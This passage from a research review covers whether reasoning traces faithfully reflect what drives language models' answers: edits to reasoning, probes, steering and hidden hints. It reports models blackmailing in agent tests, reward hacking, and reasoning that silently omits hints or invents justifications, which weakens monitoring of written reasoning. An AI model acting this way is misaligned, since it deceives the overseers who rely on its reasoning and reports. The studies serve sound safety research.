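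Another possible explanation is that models recognise foreign text as tampering and discount it. Napa, Singh and colleagues tested four large open-weight models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) and found little sign of this. The models did no better than chance at telling edited traces from unedited ones without a warning, and usually only slightly better with one, even when the researchers had deleted half the trace or replaced it with another model's. They also spotted changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

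The exception was a single irrelevant step. Told that one had been added, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, against low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. A model can evidently notice that a sentence doesn't belong, and that alone could lead it to ignore the sentence, without any idea that somebody else wrote it. (Napa and colleagues asked the models to report changes, and a model might react to an edit that it can't report.)

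In mathematics the pattern partly reverses. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had no immediate effect in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) uses text from another model to improve results. On a set of hard problems, the target model found a correct answer at least once in eight attempts 18% of the time. That rose to 23% when the other model supplied eight tokens near the start of the reasoning, and to 27% with 16 tokens. The added tokens helped by starting the target model on approaches it rarely tried by itself. Text that a model would not have written can therefore have a large effect if the model can use it.

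### When random insertions work better

Another group of researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. They also tried to keep DeepSeek-R1 from blackmail in an agent scenario, and in a separate setting they tried to stop a model from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that the designers did not intend. They compared three methods:

- Targeted substitution waits for a telltale word, cuts the text there and puts a prepared sentence in its place. The words were ones like "leverage" and "pressure" for blackmail, and "cheat" or the file name "expected.json" for reward hacking.
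- Random insertion adds the same prepared sentences at arbitrary points, on average about once every tenth of the trace.
- Resampling waits for a telltale word, goes back to just before it and regenerates until the word no longer appears, up to ten times.

Random insertion worked best in most settings, including blackmail, and the spacing between insertions made little difference. Substitution worked best on reward hacking. Resampling hardly helped, no matter how many interventions the researchers allowed. Editing the reasoning also produced gains beyond those from the best prompt they could find.

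The two teams use "resampling" for different methods. Macar and colleagues kept a new sentence only if it expressed a particular kind of thought, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The other group kept any sentence that avoided the forbidden word. A model barred from writing "leverage" can still write that the affair gives it an opening and continue with the same plan. We would expect this from the resilience results, in which planning sentences tended to come back after removal. In both sets of experiments, removing a phrase has little effect, but inserting a different thought can have a large one.

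Repetition could explain why off-policy insertions failed for one team and worked for the other. Macar and colleagues inserted a single sentence, and their table suggests that models often changed course briefly and then returned to the old plan. A prepared sentence inserted at every tenth of the trace would interrupt each return. But repetition doesn't always change the outcome. In von Recum's experiments, two large models solved nearly all their mathematics problems despite five successive wrong steps. Those models could check a wrong step against the problem, whereas nothing in the blackmail prompt refutes a reminder about ethics.

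Wording may matter just as much. The handwritten sentences in *Thought Branches* mostly raise a question without answering it, while the other group's sentences tended to give an answer. For example, in a setting about whether the model believed it was being tested, one inserted sentence was "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation." Developers train models to follow instructions, and a firm statement in the reasoning may act somewhat like an instruction. Separating these explanations would require inserting both kinds of sentences into the same traces, once and repeatedly.

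Substitution probably worked on reward hacking for a simpler reason. To copy the expected output, a model has to refer to the file that contains it, so the file name marks quite precisely where the cheating happens. Words like "pressure" are less precise markers because they also appear in many innocent sentences about deadlines.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

All these edits need a sentence to aim at. Sometimes the thing that drives a decision never appears in the reasoning.

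In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contained worked examples whose correct option was always (A). Models then leaned towards (A) on the next question and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned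 it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team then trained Claude on questions where following a wrong hint earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it disclosed this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

The admission rate depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 74.8% for R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition of admission explain the difference from Anthropic's figure. In another rerun, an older judging model counted far fewer admissions than a newer one in the same transcripts, and its result was close to Anthropic's. Even at 74.8%, R1 did not mention the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint affected its answer.

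Models may have a fairly innocent reason for not mentioning the hint. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier account of the hint experiments in *Thought Branches*, models write down intermediate results, facts they need to combine, and corrections when doing so helps them reach an answer. Repeating a hint from a few hundred tokens earlier in the prompt doesn't help in this way. Anthropic's researchers likewise note that their questions were too easy to require written reasoning. Dhoot found that when using a hint takes real computation, models tend to write it out.

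For anyone who wants to edit the reasoning, the more pressing matter is which of the two routes an unmentioned hint takes to the answer: through activations alone, or through sentences that are about something else. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava separated the two. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with a hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

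$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

averaged over questions. The first adds the hint and keeps the old reasoning. The second leaves the hint out and swaps in reasoning that the model wrote under its influence, using only traces that never mention it.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was mostly larger when a line of metadata gave the answer, while the indirect effect was mostly larger when black squares marked the right options in the examples. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained as reasoning models. A model may also just copy the hinted answer if the borrowed trace states it in the last line, which is the problem Garcia raised.

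### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the reasoning off at every sentence. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers picked 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

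They then took the first sentence of that trace, placed it after the same question with no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. In an illustration from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with no transplanted sentences and 30% with the first 8 of the trace's 30 sentences.

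The rate of wrong answers usually climbed gradually over the whole trace. If the hint had produced one decisive bad argument, the rate would have jumped at that sentence. It would have stayed flat until the last lines if the model had settled on the answer silently and only announced it at the end. The model, which now saw no hint, did not quickly throw out the reasoning it had been given.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to double-check, and the hint slightly biases many of them. Suppose a sentence favouring the wrong answer has a 5% chance of appearing at each step without the hint and a 10% chance with it. A reader couldn't detect the hint's influence from one such sentence. But over 20 steps, the chance of at least one rises from 64% to 88%, and each one makes the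 next more natural. The hint also reduced self-correction. The word "Wait", with which these models typically start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

The researchers selected traces that ended in the wrong answer, but did not compare them with traces that reached it by chance without a hint, which might show a similar climb. The curves therefore show that the text moves the model towards the answer, but are weaker evidence that the hint caused the text to have this effect. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports a further check that supports the hint's role. The sentences that most increased the chance of the wrong answer also tended to be the ones that the hint had made most likely.

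Such traces are hard to catch by reading. In informal trials, the same researchers showed hinted reasoning to other models and asked them to find the flaw. Smaller models found none, and even leading models of mid-2025, which could easily answer the question by themselves, often agreed with the faulty argument. A classifier that only counted words told hinted traces from unhinted ones 65–75% of the time, presumably because hinted traces contain less hesitation.

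### Names on a résumé

This can also happen without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a résumé and a job description for a mid-level IT position, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The reasoning in such tests almost never mentions race or gender as a factor.

The researchers grouped sentences with similar meanings from several hundred traces for each version, then measured how much the chance of a "yes" changed after the model wrote a sentence from a given group. Some effects were odd. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance by up to 7.5 points. On one résumé, noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered one candidate's chance by 2.7 points, but "So maybe he's overqualified"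 raised the chances of four others by about one point each. The paper's summary nevertheless describes remarks about overqualification as harmful.

Sentences that helped a candidate tended to be more common when the name suggested a Black woman than a White man, though the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions to which sentences the model wrote, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. That percentage comes from observed associations rather than from editing the sentences, so it is weaker evidence than the transplants.

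### Deleting the mention and keeping the effect

Suppose a hinted trace contains the line "The professor suggested B", and an overseer deletes it. The hint is still in the prompt, so the model can still use it directly when generating later tokens. The sentences that the hint made more likely also remain in the trace. The transplants go further than this edit by removing the hint from both the prompt and the reasoning, yet the remaining sentences still push the model towards the wrong answer.

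In the supplier example, deleting a remark about the user's brother would likewise leave the paragraph on Alder's delivery record in place. The edited trace would be less informative but would lead to much the same advice.

Undoing the influence takes more work, because someone has to remove its cause from the prompt and have the model rewrite the reasoning from the beginning, making all those small choices again. This is fairly easy when the cause is a hint or an applicant's name, if the overseer suspects it. But a bias can also be in the model's weights. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes preliminary experiments in which a model trained to answer "B" whenever a question contained the word "government" wrote reasoning that justified B. With a bias like that, there is no line in the prompt to remove, and regenerating the reasoning brings the bias back.

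## Reading the answer from activations before it is written

An edit to the reasoning is most likely to change the answer before that answer is fixed. The text doesn't reliably show when this happens, because a model can keep writing about alternatives long after its answer has stopped changing. Researchers therefore stop the reasoning partway through and either predict the final answer from the model's activations or make the model answer immediately.

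### Three readings of a half-finished trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Each question had four options. Some questions came from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of the MMLU exam, and mostly tested recall. The others came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

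At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. An ordinary linear probe looks at the activations of a single token, and it failed. Its accuracy on R1's MMLU-Redux traces was 31.85%, when guessing would give about 25%. An attention probe, which combines the activations of every token so far, reached 87.98%. In simplified form it computes

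$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{j \le t} a_j h_j\Big), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_{k \le t}\exp(q \cdot h_k)}$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and training sets $q$ and $W$. The weights $a_j$ let the probe concentrate on the few tokens that are informative. The linear probe's failure suggests that the model doesn't keep its answer on display at every token.

For another reading, the forced answer, the researchers cut the reasoning off, as in Lanham's early-answering test, and compared the probabilities that the model then gave to the four letters. For the last reading, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) saw only the text so far and predicted which option the reasoning model would choose. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not lean toward any option.

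On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, where the text still reads like deliberation after the model has in effect settled on an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and mostly improved together.

Two of R1's traces show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step to the last, even though R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2 until step 38, when it wrote about the difference between the versions. The probe's prediction changed at about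 the same point.

### The performativity rate

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues plotted accuracy against position in the trace and compared how steeply the curves rise:

$$\text{performativity rate} = \left|\,\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}\,\right|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average slope of a smoothed accuracy curve, one for the probe and one for the text reader. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the trace, while the text reader's rises from 35% to 90%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the rate is the difference, 0.45. In this example, an outside reader could learn a lot about the answer from the reasoning, but the reasoning barely changed what the model was going to answer.

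| Model and questions | Probe vs text reader | Forced answer vs text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones.

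The measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the text reader throughout would score 0, even though the answer was always easier to read from the activations than from the text. The rate also depends on how cautious the text reader is, because the same traces would look less performative if it guessed earlier.

Model size matters too. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy over the trace was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion one and 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer was close to unreadable at first and became readable mostly in the second half. This fits Lanham's addition problems, where larger models depended less on their reasoning for the same sums. (The comparison is rough in the middle of the range, because most of the probes for the 14-billion model didn't work, possibly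 owing to unstable training.)

### Changes of mind and stopping early

If R1 had settled on an answer before it started writing, any "Wait, let me reconsider" in the trace would not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract states that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but by these figures they were only about twice as common in traces where the probe was less confident.

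It is unclear whether the text or the activations change first. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written change seemed to come first. The results also varied with the choice of window. The order matters for editing because deleting "Wait" could prevent a change of mind that writing the word helps to cause, but would do less if the change had already happened.

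The researchers also used the probes to stop traces early. On MMLU, ending R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.

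This suggests that once the model has settled on an answer, rewriting the remaining text would have little effect, even if the edit made R1's three passes through the options sound more careful. Text from before that point helps produce the answer, so rewriting it could change the answer. However, Boppana and colleagues cut text off and did not alter it. They showed that the model doesn't need the late text, but they didn't rule out that altering it could change the answer.

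### Where the answer settles, and what later steps do

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this point more precisely and then damaged the text on either side of it. They used smaller models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics, logic and science problems. After every sentence, they closed the reasoning and made the model answer. If $p_i$ is its confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

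$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest jump, so having one doesn't show that there is a real boundary. But in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 13–23% of the way through Gemma's traces and 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS's. In a mathematics problem, such a jump would naturally come at the sentence that completes the calculation, so much of the later text may just be checking.

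Scalena and colleagues found that model family affected the boundary's position more than task difficulty did, whereas Boppana's group stressed difficulty. The two results are compatible because Scalena's group discarded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the kind of question that made reasoning on MMLU look performative.

Before the boundary, the models often held a confident wrong guess and later dropped it. GPT-OSS traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary this rarely happened, but sentences opening with words like "wait" and "but" were about as common as before. Counting these opening words showed no link with confidence. Boppana's group did find a link, perhaps because they had a language model flag only genuine changes of course. An overseer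 can't conclude from a "wait" alone that the answer is still open.

For the damage test, Scalena and colleagues took the GPT-OSS model's traces on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and shifted a share of the numbers in them by up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
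|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Early text clearly matters more, but the comparison was slightly unequal. When the researchers changed the early text, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the damage. When they changed the late text, they left the clean early text in place.

The 72% is the most useful figure for an editor because it means that damaging half of the numbers in the late text changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the model didn't need that text. The model may have copied a wrong number from the last line, as some of Garcia's models did. Rewriting late text therefore has little effect if the new version keeps the conclusion, but may well change the answer if it contradicts the conclusion.

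Forcing an answer also has a drawback, because it makes the model commit when it might have kept deliberating. Scalena and colleagues claim only that the late text has little effect on the answer they elicit. They did not test agents, which act in many steps and may not have a single final answer.

Some decisions form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that must choose between acting and abstaining. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a classifier that used text alone, then rose to 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that a probe placed at the end may only pick up information that the model has copied from its own explanation.

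### A decision or only the next word

Probes applied in the middle of a trace can have a related problem. Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, so a probe that seems to detect a decision may instead be detecting the next word.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two with a synthetic puzzle in which several candidates play the same role and only one is correct. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote out their reasoning in response to an ordinary prompt, with any built-in thinking mode switched off. The researchers used only traces that ended correctly. In each, they found the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the activations at that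 token, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

Guessing is slightly easier for the next mention, since the correct candidate is never next. With $K$ candidates, the researchers therefore compared

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big] - \Big[\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big]$$

averaged over puzzles. For Qwen, the accuracy was 0.966 for the next-mentioned candidate, against 0.234 for guessing. For the final answer it was 0.221, against 0.186 for guessing. The gap was about 0.70, and for Llama it was 0.58.

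The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell back to 0.389 two tokens after. The researchers also planted an artificial signal for the right answer in the activations, and the probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength. The low score therefore doesn't come from a probe that is generally unable to detect answers, though the model might store its answer in a form unlike the planted one.

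In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's activations from before it named one candidate with those from before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

The puzzle result shows that a probe can predict a candidate very well when no decision is readable. It doesn't show that this happened in *Reasoning Theater*, and Han and colleagues found a case where it didn't. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled on MMLU questions, with an attention probe over the whole trace so far, much like the one Boppana's group used. This time the final answer was easier to read. The probe beat the best constant guess by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next option. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe's margin for the final answer was still 0.402. On the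 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was reading the model's own choice rather than working out the solution.

The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly. The difference in task is the most likely explanation for the differing results. A model can often answer an exam question without reasoning first, but it has to work through a chain of rules to reach the answer. Forced answers also support Boppana's MMLU result, since they agreed with the probe. Han's objection doesn't apply to them because they don't involve a probe.

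### Answers that form during the reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, followed this process in small arithmetic problems such as

$$A = 1 + B,\quad B = 2 + 3;\quad A = {?}$$

The model sees three worked examples, then copies each equation, solves for $B$, substitutes the value and solves for $A$. Because every problem of a given type has the same layout, the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. This probably explains why linear probes worked here but failed on R1, where one probe had to work at any point in traces whose layouts varied.

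In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, no probe placed before the reasoning predicted $A$ with more than 26% accuracy, and for most models the best accuracy was about 18%. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%. Probes predicted the intermediate value $B$ with 29% to 67% accuracy before the reasoning and almost perfectly later. Another version of the task included a variable that the answer didn't require, and probes never predicted that variable with more than 44% accuracy.

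The model may not use a value that can be read from its activations, so the researchers also took activations from a problem with a different answer, inserted them into the current run, and checked whether the model now gave the other problem's answer. Inserting them at recent positions in the reasoning often had this effect, but inserting them at the prompt had very little. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value of $B$ was readable at the prompt about half the time, yet replacing the activations on the prompt's equation for $B$ almost never changed the value the model later wrote.

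Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful, in the sense that the answer depends on it. The task format contributes to this, because the model has been shown how to copy every equation into its reasoning and so barely needs the prompt by the end. Still, the experiment is a clear example of reasoning that an edit could redirect at almost any step. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar pattern more broadly. Probes could sometimes detect the gist of an answer early in the reasoning, but less accurately than making the model answer directly, and they could read precise answers only near the end.

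### Moving a thought into a run without reasoning

If the activations at a reasoning token already contain the solution, inserting them into a run without reasoning might produce it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using GSM8K word problems and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They had a model solve a problem step by step and saved the activations. They then gave it the same problem with an instruction to state only the answer, replaced one layer's activation at the last prompt token with a saved one, and let the model continue.

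Without the transplant, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly when told to answer directly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 19.8%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Llama reached 85% and Qwen 89%. At least one transplant led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen.

Those figures are less impressive than they look because they count the best of many attempts. The researchers tried every reasoning token in about half the layers, or nearly 3,000 transplants for a typical problem with Llama. A single transplant worked roughly 20–35% of the time, depending on the layer. When they replaced the activations behind successful transplants with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of the transplants still led to the right answer, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the instruction to answer directly.

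After a transplant, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning again, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer, about as often as with no transplant. Activations from verbs worked better than those from the numbers in the calculation, and activations from early in the reasoning worked better than late ones. These results suggest that a successful transplant often switches the model back to working step by step, and that the model then solves much of the problem by writing out new reasoning.

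The follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), reports far better results across 25 tasks. Turning the last prompt activation once towards a direction chosen for that question raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Step-by-step reasoning scored 69% with Llama and 77% with Qwen, and used about ten times as many tokens.

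To find the direction, however, the researchers needed both the written reasoning and the correct answer. They sorted the activations from a question's reasoning by whether transplanting them gave the right answer, averaged each group, and took the direction from the unsuccessful average to the successful one. On a yes-or-no question, this is nearly the same as sorting them by whether they make the model write "yes", so the direction may encode the correct answer that the researchers used to find it. A direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. The result shows that a model can reach the answer by a much shorter route when steered towards it, but not that the model had the answer before it reasoned.

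### Is the reasoning latent?

These experiments bear directly on Wang's default working hypothesis that reasoning happens mainly in internal states. It would lose its default status if experiments repeatedly showed that, with compute held equal, changing the text had more effect than changing internal states, or if extra computation alone produced the same gains.

Wang's own experiments compared changing the text, changing internal states, and adding computation, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows which gave the highest accuracy on four public test sets.

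| Task | Best intervention | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | Internal states | 1.9 points |
| Questions across several documents, with a written search plan built into the task | Text | 2.3 points |
| Competition mathematics | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

The leads are small, and the intervention that improves accuracy most doesn't necessarily act on whatever normally produces the answer. A more direct test compared corrupting the text while preserving the internal states with corrupting the states while preserving the text. Corrupting the text did 4.9 points less harm than corrupting the states on the word problems, but 1.9 points more on the document questions.

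R1's behaviour on MMLU fits Wang's view well, because the answer was present before the deliberation and the deliberation hardly changed it. The results on arithmetic and word problems fit less well, though Wang treats word problems as an ordinary case of internal states driving the reasoning. Llama solved few word problems without written steps and most of them with steps. The extra computation from more tokens could in principle explain that gain, but Lanham's model did no better when given rows of dots.

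Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as latent. An edit to the text works by changing activations, so every successful edit also changes internal states. When Kudo and colleagues changed an answer by replacing activations at the reasoning tokens, the result could fairly support either Wang's case for internal states or their own case for the written reasoning. For someone editing a trace, the useful distinction is whether the answer comes from activations at the prompt, as it seems to for many recall questions, or from activations at the written steps, as in the arithmetic problems.

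## Changing the decision inside the model and watching the reasoning follow

If an answer comes from activations at the prompt, changing those activations should change the answer. The reasoning that follows might then contradict the new answer, not address it, or justify it. Researchers test this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the prompt or weights.

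Steering doesn't always work on a signal that a probe can read. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, could predict from a small model's activations whether its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet steering against that signal raised accuracy by at most four points. (The test was a hard one, since a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer.)

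### Whether to call a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model decides between calling a tool, meaning a software function from a list it receives with the request, and replying in words. The researchers tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question about missing details or an admission that no tool fits. The other set combines two collections from the tool-use benchmark BFCL, one of simple requests that a tool can meet and one of requests for which every listed tool is irrelevant.

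Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The predictions got worse 5–10% of the way into the reasoning, then improved until they were almost perfect by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

The dip may only reflect what a single token's activations contain, even though it looks like reconsideration. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar dip when they tracked whether four reasoning models would refuse a request. They also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several final responses from the same partial trace. These responses nearly always agreed, although the activations separated refusals from other responses poorly there. As with R1's exam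 answers, an outcome can be nearly fixed even if it can't be read from the activations at every token.

The high early scores might not reflect a decision. The prompt lists the tools, so a probe could be detecting only that none of them fits the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier given only the prompt's text. In BFCL, the requests that need a tool and those that don't also come from separate collections, which may differ in other ways. The probes are less likely to be merely detecting the next word, because the tool call usually comes hundreds of tokens later.

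### Pushing the choice

To build the steering vector, the researchers took the activations just before the reasoning and averaged them over two groups of requests. Let $\mu_+$ be the average for requests on which the model called a tool and $\mu_-$ the average for the others. Then

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. For each direction, they took 100 new requests on which the unsteered model did the opposite. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the greatest strength they tried.

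| Model and test set | Thinking | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 79% | 58% |

At the lowest strength, the share of decisions flipped fell to 2% or 3% in some settings, below the 7% to 79% range given in the paper's abstract. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

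Steering also often lengthened the reasoning. When steering made GLM drop a tool call on BFCL, its average trace grew from 623 to 1,261 tokens. Qwen's traces on When2Call grew from 208 to 477 tokens when steering away from a tool call failed to change the decision, but stayed the same length when steering towards one failed.

In all eight comparisons with thinking on, the requests whose decisions flipped had longer unsteered reasoning than those whose decisions held. When Qwen was steered away from a call on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 537 tokens for decisions that flipped and 208 for those that held. The flipped decisions were probably the least settled, so they are poor examples of a choice made in advance.

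### Reasons for an imposed choice

One of the requests was "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasoned that it couldn't play the song and told the user so. With steering, it again noted that the request was about music, not volume, but then supposed that the user might have meant the volume function and set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models compare steered and unsteered traces and sort the changes into six categories. The judges agreed on the category for 161 of the tool calls that steering had produced. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented facts to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it, as in the Baby Shark trace.

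When a model was pushed away from a tool call, the main change in 61 of 88 such flips was instead extra hedging or wavering between actions. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and then asked the user for more details. Similar doubts about a request for the weather in Quintana Roo made another trace more than three times as long, but the model still made the call.

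The task explains part of this difference. A model almost always has to make something up to call a tool that is unsuitable or has missing details, while almost any doubt can justify not calling one. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered the model, which may have influenced their labels. Even so, someone who read only the Baby Shark trace would see a bad argument but no sign that a vector had caused it.

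### Steering yes-or-no answers

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar experiment on five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a description of the order of three things.

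A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on the anachronism and social questions, 0.81–0.96 on the sport questions, and 0.69–0.88 on the logic questions. Written reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on the logic questions, averaged over the models, and by about one point or less on the anachronism and social questions.

The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed correct answers, in over half of cases according to Jo's (2026) summary in *Committed Before Reasoning*. It was always more effective than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. But at high strength the random vector also changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model were guessing.

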